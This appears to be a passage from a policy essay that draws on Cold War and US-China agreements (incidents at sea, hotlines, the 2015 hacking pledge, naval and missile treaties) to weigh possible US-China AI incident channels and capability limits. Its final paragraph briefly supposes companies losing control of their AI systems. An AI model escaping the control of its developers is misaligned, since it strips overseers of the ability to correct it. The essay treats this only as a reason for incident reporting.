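In the 1960s Soviet and American ships and aircraft often harassed each other at sea. Ships bumped hulls and shone lights at each other's bridges, and pilots made mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while flying close to the US aircraft carrier Essex, killing its whole crew. The United States had proposed talks that March, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* explains that the talks took only two sessions of nine days each because naval staffs conducted them as practical discussions.

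The agreement of 25 May 1972 required captains and pilots to keep clear of the other side's formations and of ships launching aircraft, and barred them from simulating attacks. Each side had to give three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or planes. Complaints went through naval attachés, and the two navies met once a year to discuss them. The agreement did not limit how many ships either side could build.

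Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, reports that incidents between the American and Soviet navies fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of their agreement on incidents at sea. He takes these figures from another writer. US-Soviet relations were improving anyway, so the agreement may not explain the whole drop. But it also held up during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident between the two navies.

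The annual meeting helped keep the rules working. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes the meeting's hardest test, which came a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Americans charged that Soviet ships and aircraft had broken the rules six times in eight days around the USS Harlan County, which was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the May 1980 meeting in Moscow. A legal adviser objected that the meeting was the place to seek redress, and the delegation went. In 1983 the navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped". The US Navy had also responded to Soviet complaints by changing how its planes approached Soviet bombers.

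The agreement covered only the high seas. In 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships sailing close to Crimea to assert a right of passage. The two governments settled that dispute separately the next year, as McKinney (2019) recounts in a review of Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea*. McKinney also notes that Winkler used almost no Russian sources, so it is unclear how Soviet officers judged the agreement. The agreement is still in force. In 2016 Russian jets flew dangerously close to an American destroyer and a reconnaissance plane. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) called these incidents "rare hiccups" in 44 years.

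### The United States and China at sea

Washington wanted similar rules with Beijing, but China refused to use the US-Soviet agreement as a model because that would imply the two countries were enemies. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998 therefore only obliges them to meet. Alberque and colleagues say there have been as many as 40 meetings in a year under the agreement, but that meetings have frequently been suspended over political, military and economic disputes.

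In 2014, after ten rounds of talks, the two defence ministries went further and signed two non-binding memoranda, one on safe behaviour when ships meet and one on notice of major military activities. The second doesn't oblige either side to give notice. A supplement in 2015 added rules for aircraft. These and the rules for ships look much like the ones Washington and Moscow agreed in 1972. But when the United States tried to apply them in the South China Sea, China refused, saying they did not cover waters where it claims sovereignty.

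By October 2023 the Pentagon had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. The US commander in the Pacific said the most dangerous manoeuvres seemed to stop after Biden and Xi met that November. The memoranda had not changed, so a political decision in Beijing probably mattered more than their wording.

Pedrozo, a retired US Navy lawyer, had predicted much of this in 2012. He argued that the Americans and Soviets both wanted free access to the oceans, while the United States and China hold opposite views of what foreign warships may do near China's coast. He also noted that Chinese civilian agencies, not the navy, carried out most of the harassment of American ships between 2005 and 2009. An agreement between the two navies would not have covered the two cargo ships that, directed by Chinese government vessels, blocked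 the USNS Impeccable in March 2009 and forced it to make an emergency stop.

### Unanswered calls

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about 70 miles from the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea. The damaged American plane landed on Hainan, where China held the crew for eleven days. The hotline between the two presidents and the maritime agreement both dated from 1998, but for hours the US ambassador could not get Chinese officials to take his calls.

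The two militaries set up their own telephone link in 2008. Either side must request a call 48 hours ahead, except in an emergency. After an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, US defence secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. Beijing declined, and its defence ministry later said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

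Beijing had already cut other military contacts in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It cancelled calls between regional commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the maritime meetings. These channels were unavailable during the balloon crisis, when they might have been useful. At Woodside in November 2023, Xi agreed to restore them. The two countries' top generals spoke the next month, and the maritime officials met in April 2024.

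Alberque and colleagues attribute many failed calls to the Communist Party's insistence on political control over direct contact with the United States. They also cite the Pentagon's view that China treats military contact as a reward or punishment. The Pentagon is a party to the dispute, but the events of 2022 and 2023 fit its description. Senior American officers did get through in 2018, and in 2019 China started a call on the link for the first time.

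India also failed to use any of its hotlines with Pakistan after accidentally launching a BrahMos cruise missile on 9 March 2022. The missile crashed after flying more than 100 km into Pakistan. India acknowledged the accident two days later at a press conference, and some Pakistani leaders still believe it was a deliberate provocation. The AI incident channel is meant for accidents similar to this one. Both countries had nuclear weapons, and they had shared a hotline since 1971.

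A warning can also fail to reach the people who need it. In 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the announcement never reached the radar crew.

The Washington-Moscow hotline worked better. Operators tested it every hour, and in June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell the Soviet leadership that American planes heading towards the fighting in the Middle East were going to help a damaged American ship. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly want Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before an AI emergency.

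### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal secrets for commercial advantage. The pledge did not cover hacking for military or political intelligence. It was harder to keep than a promise to answer a crisis hotline, because American officials believed China was gaining a great deal from commercial theft.

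The best public evidence on compliance comes from the American security company FireEye. Its *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 262 successful break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them on American networks, by 72 groups that the company believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) reported that such breaches had fallen by 90% in two years and that China appeared to be keeping its word.

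The timing suggests that the pledge was at most part of the reason for the fall in Chinese hacking. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives FireEye's counts for three months: more than 70 break-ins in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. (Each break-in is counted in every month it was active.) Nearly half of the fall had happened two months before Obama and Xi made the pledge. But according to the legal site Lawfare, the same data show fewer than ten a month from autumn 2015, so much of the rest of the fall happened around the time of the summit. FireEye suggests that Beijing may have reduced the hacking beforehand to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit.

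The earlier fall has several rival explanations. Xi was putting military hackers under central control and punishing officials who used state resources for private gain. Security companies had exposed Chinese hacking units in 2013. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers, and FireEye's figures began to drop within weeks. John Carlin, who led the department's work against economic espionage, pointed to that indictment as an explanation, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. Obama also threatened sanctions shortly before Xi's visit.

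The fall in Chinese hacking may also have been smaller than it looked. The Council on Foreign Relations' *US-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* warns that the hackers may have become harder to detect. FireEye mostly saw its own customers' networks, and still found 13 Chinese groups breaking into companies after the pledge. Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*, wrote that FireEye's report did not prove the deal was working.

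The improvement did not last, according to US officials. In November 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond what the pledge allowed. The next month the Justice Department charged two hackers whom it linked to China's security ministry with breaking into more than 45 technology companies, and said the break-ins violated the pledge. China denied the charges. Such disputes are hard to settle because, as FireEye notes, stolen navigation technology could serve an army as well as a company.

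The pledge, together with indictments and the threat of sanctions, probably contributed to two or three years of less hacking. That was useful, but it is a poor guide to whether either government would keep a promise not to use AI against the other's power grid. Either government would also be tempted to break that promise.

### Limits on battleships and germ weapons

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the largest weapons of its time. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and similar large warships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. All five agreed to build almost no new ones for ten years. They scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships, though there were no inspections.

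In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) call the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most violations. Two American aircraft carriers weighed close to 36,000 tons, above their limit of 33,000. Japan's cruiser Atago and an Italian cruiser were each 20% heavier than announced, and the United States missed most of the Japanese violations. Coe and Vaynman regard large warships as easy to limit because spies and attachés could count battleships, but they were much worse at judging how much a ship weighed.

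The treaty held despite these violations. Nobody built a secret fleet of battleships, and the race to build them stopped for more than a decade, although competition moved to cruisers, whose numbers the treaty had not limited. Japan gave notice in December 1934 because it would no longer accept a lower ceiling than Britain and the United States had, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Chinese officials similarly object to a cap on AI that would keep China behind.

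The Biological Weapons Convention did worse. It opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975 and banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, again without inspections. The R Street Institute notes that the Soviet Union, South Africa and Iraq all broke it, but the Soviet violation was by far the largest. Moscow expanded a secret programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

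The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them. It could therefore comply with the Biological Weapons Convention without giving up anything it still wanted.

Work on better AI training methods is about as easy to hide as germ research, while a large training run, like a battleship, is easy to see but hard to measure.

### Limits on missiles

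The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first two agreements limiting missiles on 26 May 1972, a day after the naval agreement. One of these, the SALT I interim agreement, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, with land-based launchers held at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. Each side counted the other's launchers by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide launchers from them.

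Both sides largely complied but gave up little. Downs and colleagues point out that the agreement froze land-based launchers at the number each side already had or was building. It also allowed more missiles on submarines and did not stop either side from improving its missiles. Both sides fitted missiles with several warheads, so they could add warheads without adding launchers. The SALT II treaty of 1979 would have let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70%. It never took effect because President Jimmy Carter withdrew it from the Senate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

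The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to two missile-defence sites, and from 1974 to one. The limit was easier to accept because neither side then expected such defences to stop a large attack. In 1983 American satellites found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that the treaty did not allow. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and tore the radar down. The United States left the treaty in June 2002, after giving six months' notice, because it wanted defences against smaller powers.

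The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and by 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors watched the destruction and visited bases at short notice. For 13 years, Americans also monitored the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. The total ban made inspection easier, because a single missile was enough to prove a violation.

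Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. American officials gave China as another reason to leave, because it had never joined and had meanwhile built a large arsenal of missiles of the kinds the treaty banned.

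The United States and China have never agreed on a limit on nuclear weapons. Their arms control officials met in November 2023 for the first time in nearly five years, but China suspended further talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. At the time, China had about 600 warheads and the United States had about 3,700. China says it will not discuss its own numbers until the United States makes deep cuts.

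Two months after it suspended the talks, China told the United States before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific, even though the two countries have no formal agreement on such warnings. China has had one with Russia since 2009 but has refused to make one with Washington. Alberque and colleagues say Beijing worries about revealing too much about its operations.

### What the lasting agreements had in common

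The table compares what each agreement covered with how well the other side could see it.

| Agreement | Balance between the parties | What each side could see | Agreed checks | How it held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at sea, 1972 | Two large navies | Every encounter | Annual meeting | Still in force |
| Missile launch notices, 1988 | Rough parity | Every long-range launch | Permanently staffed centres in both capitals | Still in force |
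| US-China memoranda, 2014 | American lead, shrinking | Every encounter | Regular meetings, often suspended | China does not apply them in waters it claims |
| Pledge on commercial hacking, 2015 | Both skilled at hacking | Some break-ins | None | Washington alleged violations by 2018 |
| Naval limits, 1922 | Japan held at 60% of the American level | The number of battleships, but not their true weight | None | Cheating on size; ended in 1936 |
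| Ban on germ weapons, 1972 | Two superpowers and many others | Almost nothing | None | Large secret Soviet violation |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Rough parity | Radars and launch sites | Satellites | One clear Soviet violation; ended in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | More missiles on the Soviet side | Missiles, bases and factories | Inspectors until 2001 | Missiles destroyed; ended in 2019 |

Visibility helped, but it wasn't enough by itself. American and Chinese crews can see each other whenever they meet, yet their memoranda still failed in waters where the two governments disagree about the law. The agreements that lasted covered dangers both sides wanted to reduce, such as a collision between their navies starting a war or a nuclear rival mistaking a test for an attack.

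Military parity mattered more for limits than for rules of conduct. By 1972 Moscow had closed most of the gap in nuclear forces, so a freeze didn't leave either side clearly behind. Pedrozo argues that the Soviet navy's strength also made the Incidents at Sea Agreement possible. But Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, before parity, and a country doesn't need an equal force to benefit from a warning.

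AI has few of the features that made missile limits work. The two countries are close in the quality of their models but far apart in computing power. Inspectors can count chips, as earlier negotiators counted launchers, but they would learn even less about what a model can do than negotiators learned about warheads. The two governments have no agreed monitoring, and deleting a model, unlike destroying a missile, doesn't eliminate it if someone has kept a copy.

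A rule on AI incidents has more in common with the successful cases, because both governments would gain from it and incidents that cross borders tend to become known. But Alberque and colleagues think the agreement at sea lasted partly because the two navies run it themselves, which shields it from politics. By contrast, Bessent and He Lifeng run the AI dialogue alongside tariff talks. An AI rule that binds only government agencies would also leave out most of the systems, which belong to companies. Pedrozo found the same weakness in a navy-to-navy agreement.

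Even a rule of conduct can be too ambitious. In 2000 Washington and Moscow agreed to build a joint centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share early-warning data around the clock, but it never opened. The two sides argued about money, liability and taxes, and Russia refused to carry out a related deal on launch notices while the United States was building missile defences in Europe. The 1988 agreement survived the same disputes. It requires only a short message at least 24 hours before a test, giving the planned date, launch area and expected landing area.

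### Does good compliance mean much?

Rules of conduct may have a good record simply because they require little. Downs and colleagues make this argument about international agreements in general, in response to scholars who had found that states mostly keep their agreements without the threat of punishment and concluded that punishment matters little.

To explain the flaw in this reasoning, they describe a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done harm. She goes to 15 concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and 15 in a district that has not. The two orchestras make about the same number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her district's orchestra may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, governments choose which agreements to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect somebody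 to break.

Downs and colleagues therefore look at an agreement's "depth", meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff if they had no agreement. If both cut their tariffs by 5%, a threat to suspend the deal for two periods is enough to prevent cheating. With larger cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal, so a deeper agreement needs a longer punishment. Even if a single violation ended the deal for good, cuts above about 37% would not hold. These figures depend on the model's assumptions.

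Downs and colleagues find the same pattern in trade. As governments accepted stricter rules in the 1990s, they also gave the new World Trade Organization stronger powers to authorise retaliation. In arms control, states mostly kept to SALT I, which was shallow, but often broke the deep naval treaty. The INF Treaty doesn't fit the argument well because it was deep but had no built-in punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was changing so much that nobody can say what it would have done without the treaty.

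Some US-China agreements on AI look very shallow by this measure. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons probably didn't change either government's behavior, since neither planned to let a machine decide on a launch. Perfect compliance with it would therefore be no evidence that the two countries can keep harder promises.

Easy agreements can still be useful. Downs and colleagues write that "nothing is wrong" with a shallow agreement in itself, and their argument is about cases where each side gains by cheating. Drivers keep to the same side of the road with little enforcement because they gain nothing from breaking the rule, and the rule still saves many lives. A rule requiring notice before a missile test is similar. The agreement at sea went further by changing how captains behaved, and the number of incidents fell.

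Limits can have a worse compliance record than rules and still achieve as much. Governments cheated on the naval treaty because it restricted something they wanted, but it still halted battleship building. The INF Treaty collapsed after 32 years, but the missiles destroyed under it were not rebuilt. A fair comparison should consider how much each agreement changed as well as how many states complied with it.

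Narrow rules are easier to attain, but their value also depends on how much good they would do. Suppose, for illustration, that an incident channel has an 80% chance of being agreed and kept, and would then reduce the danger from AI by 2 units. Its average benefit is 1.6 units. A capability limit that would reduce the danger by 100 units has a smaller average benefit, 1 unit, if its chance is 1%, but a larger one, 2 units, if its chance is 2%. Nobody can estimate such small chances well enough to say which figure is right. The governments also don't have to choose between the two, unless agreeing on one makes the other less likely.

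### Do small agreements lead to larger ones?

People who think small agreements lead to larger ones often point to 1963, when Washington and Moscow signed the hotline agreement on 20 June and the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968 and SALT I in 1972. Andrade's essay in China Focus similarly treats the Lima statement as a starting point for agreements on AI. He draws a comparison with aviation, where technicians agreed on how to measure safety before governments agreed on what to do about the results.

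The United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating about nuclear tests since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis frightened them into finishing both the hotline agreement and the test ban. The order of the two agreements is therefore not enough to show that the first led to the second. The hotline went into service only at the end of August 1963, after they had signed the ban, so using it cannot have built the trust that made the ban possible.

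There is better evidence that small agreements can set up systems that larger ones later use. In 1987 Washington and Moscow set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, staffed offices for exchanging official notices. The centres carried the notices of missile launches that the two sides agreed to exchange in 1988, and later many of the notices required by arms control treaties. The START I treaty of 1991 widened the duty to give notice of launches and required each side to share flight data from its missile tests.

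Small agreements can also stall when negotiators tie them to large ones. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union notify each other of all long-range missile tests. The Soviets refused to consider such measures separately from a final treaty on nuclear weapons, and talks on that treaty broke down in 1983. In May 1988 the two sides took the launch notices out of the treaty negotiations. They signed an agreement on the notices within weeks, three years before they signed the treaty, START I.

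In the early 1970s, rules and limits came out of the same negotiations. Alberque and colleagues describe how the United States and the Soviet Union raised subjects such as nuclear accidents and missile warnings in the SALT talks, then settled them in separate agreements. Governments seriously discussing limits have reason to agree on rules as they negotiate. The United States and China have had no such negotiations on AI.

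Small agreements can also lead only to more small agreements, as the US-China maritime record shows. Since 1998 the two countries have added a defence telephone link, policy talks, the two memoranda and the supplement on aircraft. They still have no binding rules for encounters between their ships and planes, and no limit on any weapon.

A small agreement can take the place of a larger one. President John F. Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests in 1963, but Washington wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and Moscow would allow no more than three. They settled for a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could monitor from a distance. To win over his military chiefs, Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests. The treaty ended most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, which removed much of the pressure for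 a full ban. About two-thirds of all American nuclear tests came after the treaty. Countries did not sign a full ban until 1996, and it has still not taken effect.

Similarly, if an AI incident channel prevented the most frightening accidents, voters might worry less while companies went on building more capable systems. But there is little sign so far that the channel has displaced a limit. Both governments had rejected a slowdown before they agreed on the channel, whereas Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had both said they wanted a full test ban.

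Small AI agreements would be more likely to lead to larger ones if they gave the two governments information they now lack. Reports of serious incidents could show how often companies lose control of their systems, and shared tests could give the governments a common way to measure dangerous abilities, whereas an unused hotline would do neither. The reports or the tests could change what the governments want, and a later limit would need the same measurements.
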